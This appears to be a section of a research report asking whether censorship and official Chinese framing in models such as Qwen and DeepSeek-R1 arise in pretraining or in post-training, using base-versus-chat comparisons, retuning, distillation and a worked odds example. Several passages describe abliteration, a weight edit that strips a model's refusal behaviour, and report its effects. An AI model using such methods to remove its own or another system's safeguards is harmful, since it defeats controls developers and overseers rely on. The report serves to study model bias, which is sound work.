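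The routing in Qwen or DeepSeek could still have originated before chat training. A base checkpoint that had learned official framing from state media, or refusals from synthetic text, could produce the same probe scores and response to edited activations after chat training. Alibaba has published the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so anyone could give it Frank's 16 Chinese prompts as plain transcripts and have people rate the continuations. If the continuations' average framing score were close to the chat checkpoint's 4.33, post-training could not be the main source of official framing in that model.

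## What happens when the same weights are trained again or edited?

Comparing a base checkpoint with its chat checkpoint shows only the effect of the developer's own tuning. A stronger control is to keep the base checkpoint and change the tuning. For example, researchers could tune Qwen's base checkpoint on instructions about cooking, travel and arithmetic, with no political content and no answers written by a Chinese chat model. They could then ask the new assistant and Alibaba's the same questions in the same template, which would remove most of the problems with prompt formats. If Alibaba's assistant refused to discuss Tiananmen and the new one described the shootings, the refusal would depend on Alibaba's tuning. If both gave the official account, the base checkpoint would be the likely source.

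Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a Chinese model with a proper count of answers. But companies and hobbyists have retrained or edited the public weights for other reasons, and some of their results can substitute for parts of it. How much we can learn from each result depends on the starting checkpoint and the training data.

### Another tuning of Qwen 2

In June 2024, Leonard Lin, who trains Japanese-language models, was deciding whether to build on Qwen 2. In *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Lin describes Alibaba's chat version as heavily tuned to meet Chinese government requirements. Lin also tried Dolphin, a family of assistants that Cognitive Computations had tuned from Qwen 2, and wrote that they "don't seem to suffer from significant (any?) Chinese RL [reinforcement learning] issues".

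According to Lin, the Dolphin models were trained from the Qwen 2 base checkpoints. If so, they share a base with Alibaba's chat models and differ only in tuning, so Alibaba's tuning introduced the refusals. If Cognitive Computations had instead trained Dolphin from Alibaba's chat checkpoint, the same result would show only that more training can remove refusals.

Willison (2024), who linked to the post on 9 June, took the result to mean that tuning can cancel out censorship "in the base model". That is a different claim, because it assumes the base checkpoint was already censored. Neither Lin nor Willison reported asking the base checkpoint the questions, so both readings remain possible. Dolphin, which Lin calls unaligned, isn't a neutral tuning either, because training meant to prevent refusals in general could have suppressed any that the base checkpoint had learned.

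Lin gave no refusal counts for Dolphin and advised anyone building on the base checkpoint to test it for problems from pretraining. The result is worth following up, and somebody could count Dolphin's refusals in an afternoon using Lin's published questions.

### Removing refusals from the weights

Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove the refusal direction. People use it to make "uncensored" copies of chat models. One advantage over further tuning, for this report's question, is that abliteration adds no new training text, so whatever an abliterated model writes about Taiwan comes from what it learned before the edit.

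Lin abliterated Qwen2-7B-Instruct and cut its refusals on the sensitive questions from nearly 100% to about 20%, with little change on general benchmarks. But the edited model's English answers resembled the original model's Chinese ones. When asked about the internment camps in Xinjiang, it called them "a complete lie".

The unedited model's behaviour helps explain this. When Lin repeatedly asked it the same question about the Uyghurs, it defended counter-terrorism measures, then gave a bland account of economic development, then refused to answer. Refusal was one of several ways the model could respond, and removing it left the others.

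#### Two edited pairs in three scripts

Ko measured the same effect in October 2026 with two chat models, NVIDIA's Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and an abliterated copy of each. Scores in the table run from −1, where a model always accepts Beijing's position and rejects the opposing statement, to +1, where it always does the reverse. Where a cell has three figures, they are for Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English.

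| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Refused answers about 1989 | 23 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Score on the events of 1989 | +0.09, −0.01, +0.06 | +0.52, +0.42, +0.67 |
| Score on Taiwan's status | −0.07, −0.36, −0.15 | +0.20, −0.15, +0.20 |
| Probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic | 0.92, 1.00, 0.90 | 0.77, 0.98, 0.80 |
| Answers calling Taiwan (or similar) an "inalienable" or "integral" part of China | 166 of 243 | 115 of 243 |

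The edit removed every refusal on 1989 but left the model's position on Taiwan largely unchanged. The edited model still agreed in all three scripts that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic. It also still used some of the official vocabulary for 1989, such as "political turmoil", without attributing it to anyone.

The edit changed the model's responses to statements about 1989 as well as its refusals. The original Qwen was about equally likely to agree that the army fired on civilians and that it didn't (0.57 and 0.58 in Traditional Chinese). The edited copy clearly favoured the true statement in every script. Since the edit added no text, the fact must already have been in the weights, so the chat checkpoint's near-equal scores weren't due to missing knowledge. This would have been hard to learn from the original model's 27 written answers, none of which mentioned soldiers firing on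 civilians.

Even so, the edited model's answers about 1989 were inconsistent. In Simplified Chinese, it agreed with probability 0.67 that the movement was a peaceful call for democracy and with probability 0.60 that it was a counter-revolutionary riot.

Only one of Bolt's 243 answers was a refusal, so the edit had little to remove, and it raised Bolt's scores by only 0.05 or 0.06. Bolt still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic far more readily in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones. The original model had scored 0.91 in Simplified and 0.06 in Traditional. For both models, the script of the question changed the Taiwan score more than the edit did in most comparisons, and for Bolt the effect of script was roughly ten times as large.

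#### Could web text explain the difference between scripts?

To see whether pretraining text might be responsible, Ko sampled 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, an open collection of web pages for training language models. In every document that mentioned Taiwan, a program searched for terms typical of Beijing's usage, such as "Taiwan authorities", and for terms that treat Taiwan's institutions as those of a state, such as "Legislative Yuan".

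| Documents that mention Taiwan | Simplified | Traditional |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 35,050 | 17,781 |
| Contain a term typical of Beijing's usage | 14.5% | 3.9% |
| Contain a term for Taiwan's state institutions | 4.5% | 11.4% |

Beijing's terms were 3.7 times as common in the Simplified documents. The difference was about as large when Ko compared pages within the same type of web domain, so hosting in mainland China doesn't fully explain it. A model that learned from this text could associate Simplified characters with Beijing's position before any chat training.

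More than 80% of the documents contained no term from either list, so the count measures political vocabulary rather than the stance of whole pages. FineWeb-2 also isn't the training corpus of either model. NVIDIA's model card for Bolt lists post-training data that the company generated with models from Chinese developers. If those models gave Beijing's position in Simplified Chinese, Bolt could have learned to do the same from that data. The web count makes a pretraining origin plausible, but it doesn't rule out post-training as the source.

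One of Bolt's stock replies almost certainly came from post-training. When Ko asked in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan independence, Bolt and its edited copy replied eight out of 12 times that they were language models trained by NVIDIA researchers. The reply was in Simplified characters even when the question was in Traditional ones. It most likely came from NVIDIA's own examples, since it names the company, yet abliteration didn't remove it. Behaviour that survives abliteration can therefore still come from chat training, so Qwen's remaining position on Taiwan doesn't have to come from pretraining.

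#### How far to trust Ko's results

Ko had no base checkpoints, so the study can't show which stage of training produced any of the positions. All four models were heavily compressed versions that store most of their weights in about 2 bits each. This kind of compression can change a model's answers, so the full-size versions may behave differently. In the Qwen pair, the edited copy stores 89 of its 144 changed blocks of weights at a higher precision than the original does, so some of the difference between the two could come from precision rather than the removal of refusals.

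Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, bases the favourable end of the scale on Taiwan's constitution and actual government. Someone who rejects that standard can still use the results, because the change between an original model and its copy doesn't depend on which end of the scale is called correct.

### Does cheap removal show that the bias came late?

In November 2026 the American company Nous Research published Arete-27B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that it had tuned "to reinforce Western values". It tested the model on 803 prompts in seven categories, including free speech, democracy, free markets and the environment. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports that after tuning on about 52.8 million tokens, the share of answers with propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, about the same as for the Western models in the test. Nous concludes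 that the bias layer in such a model is shallow, "applied late" and "applied thin".

These are a company's results for its own product, on a test it designed. The drop from about 177 of 803 answers (22%) to about eight (1%) is far too large to be chance. The grader may have counted refusals as well as official framing, because *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, a Russian news report, describes the same figure as answers containing restrictions. According to the report, the average score for factual accuracy also rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, which is a real gain but much smaller than the near-disappearance of propaganda would suggest.

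The amount of training needed to remove the bias isn't good evidence that Alibaba introduced it in post-training, because further training can overwrite what a model learned at any stage. Nous could still be right about where the bias came from. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, training on 6,400 scripted news articles was enough to make Llama 2's answers clearly more favourable to the Chinese government. If a few thousand articles can add a bias after pretraining, a few thousand with the opposite slant could presumably hide one the model learned during pretraining.

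Ko got a similar result without any training. A four-sentence system prompt describing the Republic of China (Taiwan) as a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction raised the abliterated Qwen's scores on Taiwan's status to between +0.93 and +0.97. It also raised the scores on 1989 to between +0.82 and +0.90, although it didn't mention 1989. Because the prompt shifted the answers without changing the weights, the ease of removing a leaning doesn't show when in training it arose.

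Nous also calls the cost of the extra tuning "insignificant" compared with that of pretraining. Almost any tuning would look small by this measure, because a developer's entire post-training usually uses far less text than pretraining. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, nearly 700,000 times as many as Nous used.

If Arete can now give detailed accounts of many events that Qwen3.8 would not discuss, most of the facts were probably already in Qwen3.8's weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that training a filtered model on 305 million tokens about a removed subject restored its knowledge only slowly, and Nous used about a sixth as many tokens across seven broad categories. A few of the facts could have come from the tuning. According to the Russian report, it relied on Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, presumably to write the example answers.

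#### A better test of the claim

To test whether the bias was added late, a researcher needs to tune a base checkpoint without teaching it the opposite position. Nous most likely started from Alibaba's chat checkpoint, since Qwen's release list shows no base checkpoint for Qwen3.8. The smaller Qwen3.5 models have both, so a researcher could give the base checkpoint the neutral tuning on cooking and arithmetic. If the resulting assistant used the official framing, that would contradict the claim that the developer added it late, at least for that model. The claim would be supported if the framing was absent and the assistant did well on matched control prompts.

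A second option is to train the chat checkpoint on unrelated text. The circuit-breaking model in O'Brien and colleagues' study recovered its suppressed knowledge after training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. If the bias in Alibaba's chat model is a shallow change to a model that would otherwise answer frankly, it might wear off in the same way. This test would be more informative than training on frank answers about Tiananmen, because the model couldn't have learned any frank answers it then gave from the new text. If the bias persisted, it could have come from either pretraining or chat training.

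The Israeli firm Hirundo has made a claim like Nous's. It told CBS News (*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*) that it had found a way to remove Qwen's bias by editing the model and would publish a "Westernized" version. As with Arete, success would show that the behaviour can be changed, whichever training stage it came from.

### Can censored answers pass from one model to another?

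Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher model. If a student that started from uncensored weights becomes censored after training on a censored teacher's answers, then example answers are enough to produce censorship, without a censored corpus.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied this with DeepSeek-R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. They first collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that one of three American models had flagged as unsafe. Of these prompts, 90% came from Reddit and Twitter posts. R1 skipped its reasoning on them, giving a standard positive statement about China in 97.3% of cases and refusing in the other 2.7%.

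Those percentages cover only prompts that the researchers selected because R1 censored them, so they don't measure how common censorship is. Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship on these prompts.

The missing reasoning is also a clue to when R1 learned this behaviour. R1 learned in post-training to write its reasoning between a pair of special markers, and it almost certainly learned then to leave the space between them empty on Chinese politics. It could have learned the wording of its statements in pretraining, since sentences about Taiwan being part of China "since ancient times" are common in state media.

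The paper describes the censorship as embedded in R1's "base model", which could mislead readers because the phrase here means the downloadable version of the finished model, not a base checkpoint. It also presents R1 as the first case of such censorship in a model that people run on their own machines, but Lin had documented it in a downloaded Qwen model months earlier.

DeepSeek used R1's output to train several smaller models, some based on Qwen and some on Meta's Llama. Naseh and colleagues examined whether these models kept R1's censorship. They also tried to transfer it themselves, comparing ways of adding censored examples to the training data and the effort needed to keep the behaviour without making the model worse at other tasks. The Llama-based models are more useful here because DeepSeek had no part in Llama's pretraining. If one of them gives R1's standard statement on Taiwan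 and leaves its reasoning empty, the behaviour must have come from R1's answers. A Qwen-based model could already have been censored before DeepSeek trained it.

Counting refusals is a poor way to detect this kind of transfer. The DeepSeek-R1-7B that Frank tested, which must be one of the distilled models given its size, refused only two of 48 sensitive prompts. Since R1 censors mostly by giving the official line, a model distilled from it could copy that censorship faithfully and refuse almost nothing.

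#### A student that didn't copy its teacher

The San Francisco company CTGT got a more encouraging result in 2026. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured China. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence they existed, while CTGT's model answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

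CTGT builds and sells distilled models, but says the ones it sells aren't based on Chinese models. It built the research model solely to study Chinese censorship, but aimed to give it skills useful in financial services, such as pricing options. The company wanted to know whether censorship would pass to the student through subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from examples unrelated to those traits. The result suggests that this didn't happen to any great extent. It is much weaker evidence about a student trained on the teacher's answers about Xinjiang, which would teach the censored content directly.

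That distinction may reconcile CTGT's result with what happened to some of NVIDIA's models. Aleph Alpha connects the official Chinese framing in Nemotron Cascade 2 with answers by DeepSeek and Qwen models that made up only 0.04% of its tuning data. According to the Russian report, Nous had planned to use a different NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, to tune Arete, but dropped it because it already reflected Chinese values too strongly. Neither company has shown that the borrowed answers were the cause. Showing that would require training the same base checkpoint twice, once with those answers and once without.

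### Did somebody put the censorship there on purpose?

Even if all of these controls indicate that a behaviour appears only after the developer's own post-training, that doesn't mean the developer intended it. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that comparing base and chat checkpoints can't separate a planted behaviour from a side effect, and at least four different processes would produce the same result.

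The most obvious source of censorship in later training is dedicated refusal data, examples that somebody wrote or selected to teach the model to decline certain topics. Qwen's refusals in Ko's test look like the product of such data. Many used a stock sentence about being unable to discuss politics, religion, pornography or violence, often in Simplified characters when the question was in Traditional ones. Chinese rules also give developers a reason to train refusals, because under the TC260 standard a model should decline at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Refusals of this kind are therefore probably intentional, but this doesn't prove intent for any one model, because its developer could have copied the stock sentence along with thousands of other answers from an older model.

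The second possibility is copying, which requires no political motive. NVIDIA has no apparent reason to want its models to endorse Beijing's claim to Taiwan. It may not have noticed the endorsement, because its bias tests used only English, according to its model card. Bolt rejected the claim in English with near certainty, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

Broad safety tuning can look like political censorship when the test questions are badly chosen. Before building their own prompt set, Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused around 83% of them, and many were harmful requests in a Chinese setting. If a Chinese model's base checkpoint answered these prompts and its chat checkpoint refused them, the comparison would show a large effect of post-training, but so would the same comparison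 on an American model. Matched controls and a Western base-chat pair usually solve this problem for refusals. They help less with official framing, which ordinary safety training would not be expected to produce.

The last possibility is that tuning amplified a tendency from pretraining, which makes intent hard to define. A company might reward answers that avoid criticising the government without ever writing an official answer for the model to copy, and the model would then use official wording from its pretraining data. The company would have intended caution but produced propaganda, though it may not have objected to that result. The tendency itself could also arise without anyone trying to influence language models. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that Waight and colleagues suspect the pro-government answers they found across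 many countries come from how models are trained, not from a direct effort to manipulate them.

The training examples would be better evidence of intent than the weights, as would a developer's written instructions to the people who grade answers. Either would settle most cases. In *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, a newsletter on Chinese AI, Colville claims to have proof that Alibaba's models are broadly aligned towards "positive messaging" about China for foreign audiences. That proof would be strong evidence of Alibaba's intentions if it were a company document, but much weaker if it were a chat model's description of its own instructions, because models often describe their training incorrectly.

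### Why the causes don't add up to 100%

A behaviour may grow between the base and chat checkpoints because post-training amplifies a tendency the base model already had. In that case, there is no single answer to what share of the behaviour post-training caused.

The reason lies in the arithmetic of preference training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a common version of the method, the ideal result is

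new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to" and β controls how closely the training holds the model to its starting point. The new probability depends on the old one. If an official answer scores higher than a frank one by a fixed amount, the odds of getting the official answer rise by a fixed factor, whatever they were before. A model that had almost no tendency to give official answers will still give few of them afterwards.

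In this invented example, the factor is 9. Two models have the same design and preference training, but one was trained on a censored corpus and the other on an uncensored one.

| Share of answers with official framing | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored corpus | 1% | 8% |
| Censored corpus | 10% | 50% |

With training, the odds for the censored corpus rise from 1:9 to 1:1, and the odds for the uncensored corpus rise from 1:99 to 1:11, a probability of about 8%.

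The model with both influences gives official framing 49 points more often than the model with neither. Someone who compares the censored model's checkpoints sees a rise of 40 points and can attribute 82% of the total to preference training. Someone with the uncensored model would see the same training add only 7 points, or 15%. In log-odds, where the two effects do add up in this example, the share is 48%, and all three calculations are correct.

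The effect of the corpus also depends on preference training, since the corpus adds 9 points without it and about 42 with it. Adding those 42 points to the 40 from preference training gives about 82, but the whole difference is only 49. The sum is too high because most of the rise occurs only when both causes are present, and both figures include all of that part.

Log-odds don't work in every case. Real training seldom reaches the formula's ideal result, and it can only reward answers the model writes. If a model never gives an official answer during grading, there is nothing to reinforce, and its factor could be close to 1. The factor may also differ between topics, since graders probably care more about Tiananmen than about a local strike. In these cases, the two effects don't add on any standard scale.

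The added effect correctly measures how much changed after the base checkpoint, but not what share of the censorship is due to that later training. In the invented table, a comparison of checkpoints covers only the bottom row, and a neutral tuning of the same base checkpoint would still leave the top row empty. Outsiders can't fill the top row for Qwen, because they would need a second Qwen trained on an uncensored corpus. They could run the full comparison on a small scale with Waight and colleagues' design, by taking one Llama checkpoint trained on scripted news and another trained on general web pages, and giving each both a neutral tuning and one that rewards caution about Chinese politics.
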